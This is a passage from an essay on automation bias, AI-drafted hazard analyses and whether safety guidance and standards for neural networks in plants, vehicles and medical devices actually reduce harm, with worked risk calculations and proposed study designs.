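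*Trusting the Tool* offers a reason for the mixed results: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A coloured patch over part of a flame image gives the furnace operator little to check. An explanation such as "Pressure has swung by 8% in ten seconds" is more useful because the operator can check it against the gauge.

Warnings of uncertainty can also help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. A warning on every message would probably lose its effect, because operators couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

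Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both physicians and lay people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong in physicians who saw the AI's explanation first. Asking people to record their own decision before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance. A furnace operator could do this before relighting the burner, but would not have time to do it in the two seconds available to cut the fuel.

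Rejecting advice should also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort. If an operator can accept a setting with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the design encourages automation bias.

### Whether training and experience help

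Short courses can change behaviour, at least for a few days. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested questions that sometimes left out important information. Pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor questions, compared with 66.7% for those who hadn't. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group, a large effect (0.8 standard deviations).

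The final sample was 116 pupils, and classes attended according to their timetables rather than by random assignment. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the remaining group look better. Nobody tested whether the habit lasted.

Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily change how much people trust it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who did a role-playing exercise about training a language model scored 55.2 on AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a comparison group. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the comparison material also discussed AI's limitations. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between students' self-rated AI literacy and how they relied on AI. A company therefore learns little about how operators will rely on a system by asking them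 after a course whether they feel better informed.

Experience of the job gives partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

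### From hospitals to plants and vehicles

Most of these results come from medicine, and none of the trials above tested plant operators or drivers. The tendency almost certainly affects them too, since researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring tasks followed wrong advice and overlooked problems that the automation did not flag.

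The size of the effect transfers much less well to other settings. The Pakistani physicians had over 12 minutes per case, while a driver may have seconds, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent. The physicians also encountered errors in half of their cases, whereas a furnace network may appear right for years. Its operators are therefore probably more likely to stop looking for problems, and these trials hardly tested such errors of omission.

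Motivation may reduce automation bias in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found it had used paid online workers with little reason to check the answers. However, a bored operator on a night shift may be more like those workers than like a specialist taking part in a study.

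Professional training can also make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice without making them more likely to accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy cadets with members of the public on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice.

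A plant can measure how often its operators catch errors by inserting wrong advice into simulator exercises. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar exercises for clinicians. If the safety case is based on operators catching nine in ten errors, the plant needs about 30 independent exercises without a miss, according to the failure-free test formula. The operators must not know which exercises contain an error, and the exercises must include real shift conditions, such as other alarms and tiredness.

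### Loss of skill

In a Polish study described in eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. This looks more like a loss of skill or attention than automation bias, which is eWeek's term for it, because the doctors had no AI advice to follow in those procedures.

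The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the fall. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before. The AI is supposed to help, so the patients or working conditions may have changed too.

Even a modest loss of skill can undermine a safety calculation. If operators who used to catch nine in ten of a network's dangerous errors now catch only seven in ten, three times as many errors get through, even though the network hasn't changed. The same decline weakens any plan for a person to take over when the network fails. Regular practice with the network switched off, on a simulator if necessary, is a sensible precaution and shows whether skills are declining.

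### The EU's duty on AI literacy

The 2024 text of Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026, the EU replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Companies don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, but they must still take account of people's knowledge and experience and of where the system will be used.

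Legislators said they made the change mainly because a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and created extra work, particularly for smaller ones. The Commission and national governments must now help, for example by offering training opportunities. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. The recital that explains the change refers to data on the burden but gives no figures.

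Critics can argue that the new duty is hard to enforce. A company could show operators a short video once a year and claim to have supported their literacy, even if nobody learned when to override the network. Defenders can reply that the old text never defined "sufficient" either, and that a fixed number of training hours would have been a poor substitute for competence. The trial in Pakistan supports the point about training hours.

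The Act will impose further duties once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Suppliers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The amended Act may leave a gap for machinery. It lists the few articles that apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, and Article 4, the literacy duty, is not among them. Read literally, the Act therefore doesn't apply that duty to a high-risk network that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. People who work beside that robot would depend on the Machinery Regulation and ordinary workplace safety law for their training.

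### The engineer who asks for a risk assessment

Companies told HSE in its 2025 study that some engineers use language models to draft risk assessments. These engineers are users too, and they have the difficult job of noticing what is missing from the draft. The University of York advises people to take more care with generative AI when the risks are high and the output is hard to check. A risk assessment meets both conditions, and it is hard to check because nothing in the text shows that a hazard has been left out.

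The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* reports that staff asked ChatGPT to assess a laboratory experiment with a hazardous chemical, without describing the laboratory. ChatGPT produced a plausible document for a secondary school. More context would have helped, but engineers can only supply context they realise matters.

A document can also resemble expert work and be mostly wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), four models produced hazard and operability worksheets from the same plant diagram. The worksheets scored over 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The models also tended to propose procedures as safeguards, whereas HSE prefers companies to remove a hazard or control it by engineering.

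Models do better when the task has fixed rules. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) asked six models to set performance levels, which a machinery standard uses in place of SILs. The level depends on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. Several models were right about 55 to 60% of the time when given only an engineer's description of the hazard, and were much more accurate when the question also included the standard's rules. But the researchers supplied the hazards, so the test didn't show whether the models would have identified them. Newer models may do better than those in either study.

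*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains how a model's draft of a hazard analysis can make the engineer's work worse. The draft influences which kinds of hazard seem relevant, leads the engineer to spend effort checking the hazards it lists, and makes the engineer doubt any hazard the model left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis. Siddique treats these four effects as multiplying together.

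Suppose a plant has 100 hazards. The engineer would find 70 of them alone and the model finds 50. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, together they find

1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%.

If the engineer reads the draft first, and each of the four effects cuts the engineer's ability to find hazards by 20%, the engineer finds 0.7 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 29% of the 50 hazards that the model missed, or about 14. Together, the engineer and the model find 64, fewer than the engineer would have found without the model. These numbers are invented, and Siddique's parameters are estimates, so the calculation shows how a draft could do harm but not how often it does.

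However, Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, tested ChatGPT with expert review on machinery case studies, and the reviewed results agreed completely with the reference answers. This is encouraging for known hazards, but reference answers can't include hazards nobody has thought of.

The safest way to use a model is probably to finish a first analysis without it and then ask it what the analysis missed. This keeps the model's draft from influencing the engineer's search, and the engineer loses only the time needed to reject useless suggestions. The engineer should keep the first version so that an assessor can see which hazards the engineer found and which the model suggested. Fraunhofer IKS warns against just asking a model to "list hazards", because the results are hard to trace and review. It proposes a structured process in which an engineer reviews the output at checkpoints.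 HSE is still gathering evidence on such uses. Its *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers in March 2026 to take part in a survey about AI in safety-related work.

### Does awareness training shift the blame?

Critics can argue that awareness training protects the company more than the operator. If a screen's design makes wrong advice easy to accept, the company can teach operators about automation bias and have them sign a form instead of fixing the screen. After an accident, it can point out that the operator knew about the danger and accepted the advice anyway.

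*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision while the system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel. The law may not settle who is at fault. The IET asks whether an operator should count as negligent if an AI system causes harm without the operator's intent or permission, but does not answer the question.

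Operators need the information whoever is to blame. Someone who doesn't know that the furnace network struggles at low load has no reason to watch the flame more closely. Training also gives operators grounds to challenge a bad design and to refuse to run the furnace outside its operating domain, and it doesn't have to come with blame. TNO's *Balancing skepticism and blind trust* (2026) recommends that employers choose tools with built-in warnings or challenges that suit the work, and learn from mistakes without blaming employees.

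Both sides can be right, because the harm comes from using training in place of a better design. A company can reasonably train its operators, but it shouldn't lower its calculated risk because of that training unless it has measured how many errors the operators catch. These measurements also help decide who was at fault after an accident. If 12 of 20 trained operators accept the same wrong advice in a simulator, disciplining the one who accepted it in the plant won't fix the cause.

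## Whether guidance has been shown to improve safety

A plant can measure how often its operators catch wrong advice. It is much harder to find out whether all the guidance on specifying, training, testing and monitoring networks makes accidents less likely. People who say that such guidance works may mean any of four things:

- Developers and assessors can apply it to a real project.
- It changes what developers do.
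- It helps people find faults.
- It reduces harm.

Someone who works beside the furnace cares about the last of these, and it doesn't follow from the other three. Take the rule that all frames from one episode must stay in the same data set. Even if developers can apply this rule, someone has to establish six premises to show that it reduces harm.

1. The furnace developers can follow the rule.
2. They would not have followed it without the guidance.
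3. Following it reveals a fault, for example that the network misses weak flames.
4. The developers correct the fault without creating a worse one.
5. The fault would otherwise have contributed to explosions.
6. The company doesn't remove other protection because it now trusts the network more.

Trials on real projects support the first premise fairly well. Surveys are weak evidence for the second, because they describe what developers do but rarely why. There is some evidence for the third premise, but very little for the last three. In tests of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, an anomaly detector added to prevent false braking made the system miss far more pedestrians, which is a reason to doubt the fourth premise.

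Losses at each step also multiply. Suppose 100 dangerous faults would reach service across an industry. If guidance leads developers to make new checks that cover half of these faults, the checks find 60% of the faults they cover, and developers correct 80% of the faults they find, then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

of the faults disappear. A study that measured only the checks would report a 60% success rate. Accidents might fall by more or less than 24%, because some faults cause many more accidents than others.

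### The Aston and Lloyd's Register trial

Aston University and Lloyd's Register tried their guidelines on two real projects, and Nabney and colleagues reported the results in 1997. Lloyd's Register had commercial reasons to take part. According to Paven, it saw assessing neural networks as a potential new market and wanted to be the first to offer the service. It also risked its reputation, and possibly legal liability, if a network it had certified went wrong.

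In the trial, software assessors from Lloyd's Register examined whether the developers had worked in a controlled and planned way, and whether the network had passed its tests and met its specification. The guidelines mostly left developers free to choose their own methods.

The first project was Questar, the sleep monitor, which clinicians were already using as a diagnostic aid. A specialist charting a night's sleep by hand works in 30-second steps and needs about an hour. Questar scored the patient's wakefulness every second and analysed the night in ten seconds.

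The assessors praised Questar's testing and its developers' use of scripts, which made every experiment repeatable. But the developers set performance targets only at the end of the project, when a team can easily choose targets that its product already meets. They did not explicitly define who would use the system and for what, and they kept no record of their reviews with users. They also did not ask clinicians how serious each kind of wrong classification would be, although the best setting depends on whether it is worse to score a sleeping patient as awake or the reverse.

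Questar also had technical weaknesses. Its developers had calculated error bars, which show how uncertain an output is, but these were unreliable on new data. Nobody knew how a different type of recorder would affect the results.

The second project was a prototype engine controller that Aston was developing with a manufacturer. Conventional controllers look up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables, which engineers fill by tuning a real engine until it runs well. The tables typically divide each input, such as speed or load, into 16 bands, so two inputs give 256 combinations. Engineers measure only some of these, and the controller estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between the measured values. The network was supposed to replace this rough approximation with a smooth one.

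The assessors found that the developers had not fully specified the required performance or ranked their aims. An engine that burns less fuel may pollute more or be less pleasant to drive, so the ranking affects which errors training should penalise most. Results from the early data analysis were scattered through notebooks, and design features were hard to trace back to requirements. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that measurement noise was equally large everywhere. If readings are much noisier at high speed than at low speed, training that treats them alike gives the noisy readings too much influence.

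Both projects had neglected documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions. Nabney and colleagues suggest three reasons. Developers can't predict a network's performance, so they put off writing a precise specification and often never write one. No standard explained what such a specification should contain. And many developers were academics, who understood the technology well but had less experience producing commercial software. The researchers expected these problems to fade as the technology matured, and noted that many conventional programs have them too.

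The trial is good evidence that assessors can apply guidelines of this kind. The lead engineers on both projects found the assessment useful, and Questar's developers agreed that earlier targets would have helped. These responses are modest evidence that guidance could change what developers do.

The trial is weaker evidence that the guidelines themselves helped to find faults. No second group of assessors examined the projects without the guidelines, and an experienced software assessor might have noticed the missing targets and scattered notes anyway. Questar's tendency to label unfamiliar signals as "wakefulness" was already known. Aston had helped to write the guidelines and was developing one of the two products. Paven used the case studies to correct and refine the guidelines, so a fair test would have needed new projects. The trial could not show any effect on injuries, since one product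 gave advice and the other was not yet in service.

### How far teams follow recommended practice

In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues collected 29 recommended practices from research papers, company documents and blogs. They asked people who build machine-learning systems how far their teams followed each one, from "not at all" to "completely", and analysed 313 responses. The table ranks some of the practices that matter most for safety, with 1 as the most followed.

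| Practice | Rank out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Express the aim of training in a clear, measurable form | 1 |
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and training scripts | 3 |
| Control the labelling process strictly | 11 |
| Monitor networks continuously in use | 12 |
| Check that input data are complete and balanced | 18 |
| Log each prediction with the model version and input | 19 |
| Check all data from outside sources | 22 |
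| Try new models in shadow mode | 25 |
| Rerun earlier tests automatically after changes | 27 |

Fewer than 10% of respondents said their teams completely followed the practice of checking outside data, and about 34% said they followed it "mostly" or "completely". The low rank for rerunning tests is more worrying for a safety engineer, because retraining a network to fix one fault can bring back another. Technology companies followed more of the practices than other companies did, so a factory's small industrial supplier may follow fewer of them than these averages suggest.

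Serban and colleagues also asked about four effects: how quickly the team could experiment, the quality of its software, how well its specialists worked together, and whether it could trace results back to their data and settings. They trained statistical models to predict these effects from the practices. On responses held back for testing, the better models' predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the actual answers, where 1 means both are in the same order.

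The fit is remarkably close, but each respondent described both the practices and the effects. Someone who is proud of their team will probably rate it highly on both. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the perceived effects are real, and none of the four effects is safety. Popularity doesn't reliably indicate usefulness either. *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* reports that many teams write reusable scripts for cleaning data, but that this has only a limited effect on whether they can reproduce their results.

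More recent surveys concentrate on monitoring. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries, 70% of whom had encountered problems with systems in use, such as declining accuracy or slow responses. Most preferred automatic monitoring, but many still monitored by hand because the tools were too complicated or didn't suit their systems. Respondents also found it hard to set alarm thresholds and complained of alert fatigue. Naveed and colleagues cite another survey, of 188 practitioners, in which Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in production had no monitoring at all.

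Perhaps few of these people work on safety functions. In the survey of 91, the most common field of experience was education, at 27%, while healthcare accounted for 12%. The surveys also don't show whether guidance caused any team to change its methods. A team may keep old versions of its data because a customer insists, or because the team once lost a good model. To test the second premise, researchers would need to follow similar teams before and after some of them received the guidance.

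### Whether anyone has tested software safety standards

Much of the guidance on neural networks adapts older standards for conventional software. Evidence that those standards reduce accidents would be some reason to expect the same of the newer guidance. Graydon and Holloway examined the older standards for NASA in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, following a workshop they held on the subject in 2014. They found little compelling evidence that standards such as IEC 61508, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software are effective overall.

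The title refers to accepting software because it meets a standard that nobody has tested. People who do this are running an experiment, since they find out only later whether the systems are safe. They probably won't learn whether the standard helped unless someone collects suitable data along the way.

The workshop participants could not agree on one meaning of "works". Graydon and Holloway group the proposed meanings into four, and the last column of the table below lists what a study of each might measure.

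| A standard works if it... | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| limits the uncertainty in a claim about safety or correct behaviour | How many approved systems later turn out to have dangerous faults |
| prevents particular mistakes, or catches them | How often those mistakes reach service before and after its introduction |
| makes developers more competent, or keeps out incompetent ones | How well developers perform on realistic tasks |
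| gives assessors the power to demand improvements | How often assessors get an unsafe design changed |

The standard DO-178C mainly concerns whether software meets its requirements, so a program could satisfy the standard and still be dangerous if the requirements were wrong.

Graydon and Holloway are not persuaded that aviation's excellent safety record is evidence for its strict standards, although defenders of the standards often cite it. Careful developers might be responsible for both the compliance and the safety, and several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building safe software without any standard. Nobody has accurately measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and assessors seem to differ in how strictly they apply the rules. A standard that suited older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or autonomous systems.

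Researchers can evaluate a standard without accident data. Graydon and Kelly, in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, propose doing so by examining the standard's implicit argument. A critic could then look for gaps in that argument. For example, a standard might require test data to be "representative" but give no reason to think that its checks would establish this. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, judged standards by whether they help developers, assessors and users, and found the existing ones inadequate for all three. One of their tests was whether an assessor can determine compliance objectively.

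Such checks can show that a standard is defective, but not that it is effective, because it may lack something nobody has thought to check.

The skill of the people who apply a standard may matter as much as its text. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, sketched experiments to test the claim that regulators need more competence to apply standards that set goals than to apply those that prescribe methods. The results would be useful in Britain, where most safety law sets goals.

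In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) selected 43 of 885 papers and extracted 54 methods for making neural networks more dependable. They concluded that engineers still had to establish how using these methods relates to confidence that failures are rare enough. In 2026, Nirujan and colleagues found a shortage of realistic evaluations, which suggests that this work is still incomplete, at least for monitoring and release controls.

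### Validation and recalls of AI medical devices

Researchers can compare US approvals of medical devices with later recalls, which provides some evidence about what happens after approval. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that devices were recalled more often if they lacked clinical validation, meaning tests of how well they work in medical use. According to MedTech Dive, the study covered 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

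*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Missing information doesn't always mean that nobody did a study. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, half of the devices had reported clinical performance studies when they were approved, a quarter were reported to have had none, and for the remaining quarter or so it was unclear whether there had been a study.

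Most of the studies looked back at existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the recall study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. By Lunde's count, the same is true of devices in general, so the remark would probably hold even if trials made no difference. The relevant evidence is the comparison between validated and unvalidated devices.

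That comparison supports the view that testing in realistic conditions catches faults, but other explanations are possible. Suppose validated and unvalidated devices are equally faulty, and a serious fault shows up once in 10,000 uses. The fault has about a 10% chance of showing up in a device that hospitals use 1,000 times, and is almost certain to show up in one they use 100,000 times. If the unvalidated devices are used more, they will have more recalls. Larger manufacturers' devices may be recalled more for this reason. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that publicly traded companies made over 90% of the recalled units.

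A recall also doesn't mean that anyone was injured. A manufacturer that monitors its product closely may find a fault and recall the product before it harms anyone. Counting recalls can therefore make a careful manufacturer look worse than a careless one that never discovers the fault.

Recalls also do not always follow a pattern that regulators could have spotted beforehand. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices of all kinds, most of which are unlikely to contain AI. More than a third of those approved in a ten-year period had serious recalls, and the recalled devices had no consistent characteristics. Clinical validation is well worth requiring for other reasons, but nobody yet knows how many recalls it would prevent, let alone how many injuries.

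### What incident records can show

Accident investigations can show where systems go wrong. HSE's *Out of Control* (1995) examines 34 control-system incidents, but it can't show whether plants that followed a particular standard had fewer incidents, because it contains no information about plants that had none.

A standard may be useful even if most incidents occur at plants that follow it. Suppose 90 of an industry's 100 plants follow a standard and have 20 incidents between them, or 0.22 each. If the other 10 plants have 14 incidents, they average 1.4 each, which is more than six times the rate.

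*Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, by Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, describes a project to develop a method for classifying the causes of incidents that would match IEC 61508. Users at two organisations were to try it on typical incidents, including minor ones, because companies already give major accidents special treatment. HSE then hoped to collect more data anonymously from several companies. Bowell and colleagues expected some organisations and individuals to resist reporting. This could distort comparisons, because a company that reports every near miss can easily look more dangerous than one that hides them.

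To tell from crash data whether guidance makes automated vehicles safer, researchers would have to know how many crashes occurred, how far the vehicles drove, on what roads, and which practices their developers followed. Naveed and colleagues cite a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot as confirmation that companies need to monitor machine learning. A crash can show that a danger is real, but to show that monitoring would have prevented the crash, investigators would have to establish that a monitor would have detected the error early enough for the car to avoid the collision.

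Registries might eventually supply some of the missing figures. The review by Nirujan and colleagues includes a study on Assess-AI, a registry for monitoring how medical imaging AI performs in real use. An industrial version could record how many demands each network handled, how many it missed, and which guidance its developers followed.

### Why reduced harm is hard to demonstrate

Even with honest reporting, serious accidents are too rare for most comparisons. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that developers of safety-critical software don't expect it to fail in operation at all, so researchers can't expect to evaluate standards by counting failures.

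Suppose each furnace explodes on average once in 1,000 years without the guidance and once in 2,000 years with it, which would be a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 50,000 furnace-years of operation in each group. They would expect about 50 explosions in the group without the guidance and 25 in the group with it. With 1,000 furnaces in each group, the study would take 50 years, and by then the networks and guidance being tested would no longer be in use.

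Comparisons are also misleading if careful companies adopt guidance first. Suppose an industry has 50 careful companies, each with a 10% chance of an incident in a given year, and 50 careless ones, each with a 30% chance. The guidance has no effect whatever, but 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones adopt it. The adopters can expect

40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 7 incidents,

and the other 50 companies can expect

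10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.3 = 13.

Companies that adopted the guidance have just over half as many incidents as those that did not, and a trade association could truthfully publish these figures as a success story. Researchers could compare companies of similar size and age, but it would be hard to account for differences in how careful the companies are, because carefulness is hard to measure.

Poor records of who followed the guidance can hide a real benefit. Suppose the guidance cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. If only half of the companies that claim to follow it really do, the average for that group will be 15%. If a quarter of the companies that don't claim to follow it do so anyway, their average will be 17.5%. The difference between the groups will then be 2.5 percentage points instead of 10. Such confusion is likely, since companies have told HSE that they adhere to TR 5469,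 which contains no requirements. Companies may also refuse to release their records because they fear lawsuits or don't want to help competitors, as Graydon and Holloway note.

### Acting without outcome evidence

In *Standards and Reform*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2015) answered a suggestion that standards should include only empirically verified procedures. Ladkin replied that standards would then have to drop risk analysis, because nobody had shown that it makes systems less prone to dangerous failures. Ladkin could not think of a case in which engineers had built a system both with and without risk analysis and compared the results. Few engineers would take this lack of evidence as a reason to stop analysing risks.

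Some practices don't need a trial or accident statistics to justify them, such as keeping all frames from one episode in the same data set, or counting missed demands instead of quoting an accuracy figure.

A practice may also be worth its cost even if its effect is uncertain. Suppose an extra review costs £20,000, and an explosion would cause harm and damage that the company values at £50 million. If an explosion is expected once in 2,000 years, the chance of an explosion during 20 years of operation is about 1%, so the expected loss is £500,000. The review is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 4%, so the company doesn't need to know whether the reduction is 10% or 40%.

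Opponents can reply that the £20,000 might do more good as part-payment for an independent pressure switch, whose failure rate engineers know from long service. Guidance that demands a lot of paperwork also takes time away from testing, and critics have long complained that software standards are expensive and focus too much on process.

Strict rules can also delay equipment that saves lives. Graydon and Holloway cite systems that warn pilots when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. These are far too complex to build from simple hardware, so a regulator who had insisted on simple hardware would have kept them out of cockpits. Rules can become outdated too. A ban on most backward jumps in a program may once have prevented mistakes in low-level code, but it makes no sense for most modern programming languages.

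The most serious objection to untested guidance is that it may create false confidence. If a company removes a light curtain because its camera-based neural network "follows best practice", workers may be in more danger than they would be without the guidance.

On balance, there is a strong case for practices that make evidence trustworthy, such as properly separating test data, and for independent protection with a known failure rate. The case is weaker for elaborate templates and reports whose effect on the network is unclear. A company can follow either kind of guidance without claiming a numerical benefit, and should keep its other protection until measurements justify a change.

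### A feasible study with planted faults

Researchers could test the third premise, that guidance helps people find faults, fairly cheaply. Graydon and Holloway mention experiments in which people search for defects that researchers deliberately put into software. The same method would work for the documents that describe a neural network.

The researchers would prepare several sets of documents for a system like the furnace, each with a specification, data records, test results and a safety argument. They would plant faults in most of the sets. In one, the 50 test episodes might all come from five shifts. In another, the developers might have relaxed a limit after seeing the results, or left low loads out of the training data. A few sets should contain no planted faults, to identify assessors who find faults only because they object to everything.

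People who have not read the guidance should choose the faults, preferably from real projects, because otherwise the guidance might simply list the answers. The researchers would then randomly assign assessors to use either the guidance or a general software checklist of similar length. Both groups need the same amount of time, because assessors might find more faults just by looking for longer. Whoever marks the reports should not know which group an assessor was in.

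Suppose assessors with the general checklist find 50% of the faults on average, those with the guidance find 65%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The study would need about 28 assessors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone first assessed one set of documents without any guidance, the researchers could adjust for differences in ability. With a correlation of 0.6 between the first and second scores, about 18 assessors in each group would be enough.

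The researchers could also ask how confident each assessor is that a set contains no serious fault. Rushby and colleagues propose experiments to test a theory that uses confidence in the absence of faults to predict operation without failures. If assessors who are 90% confident are right only 60% of the time, companies should not put much weight on such judgements in a safety case.

Recruiting participants would be the main difficulty. Students are easy to find but may not behave like experienced assessors, and professionals have little time. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could let employees volunteer during working hours, much as they do for reviewing research papers, and that a website could match volunteers to studies.

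A larger experiment could also cover the second and fourth premises. Researchers would ask teams to build a person detector for the same robot cell and give the guidance to a random half of them. They would record what each team did, then test every network on the same hidden set of staged entries into the cell, with the robot disabled. The number of teams would matter more than the number of entries, because testing one network on 10,000 entries evaluates only one team's work. The researchers would compare missed people rather than injuries, but the results would show whether teams with the guidance build safer networks.
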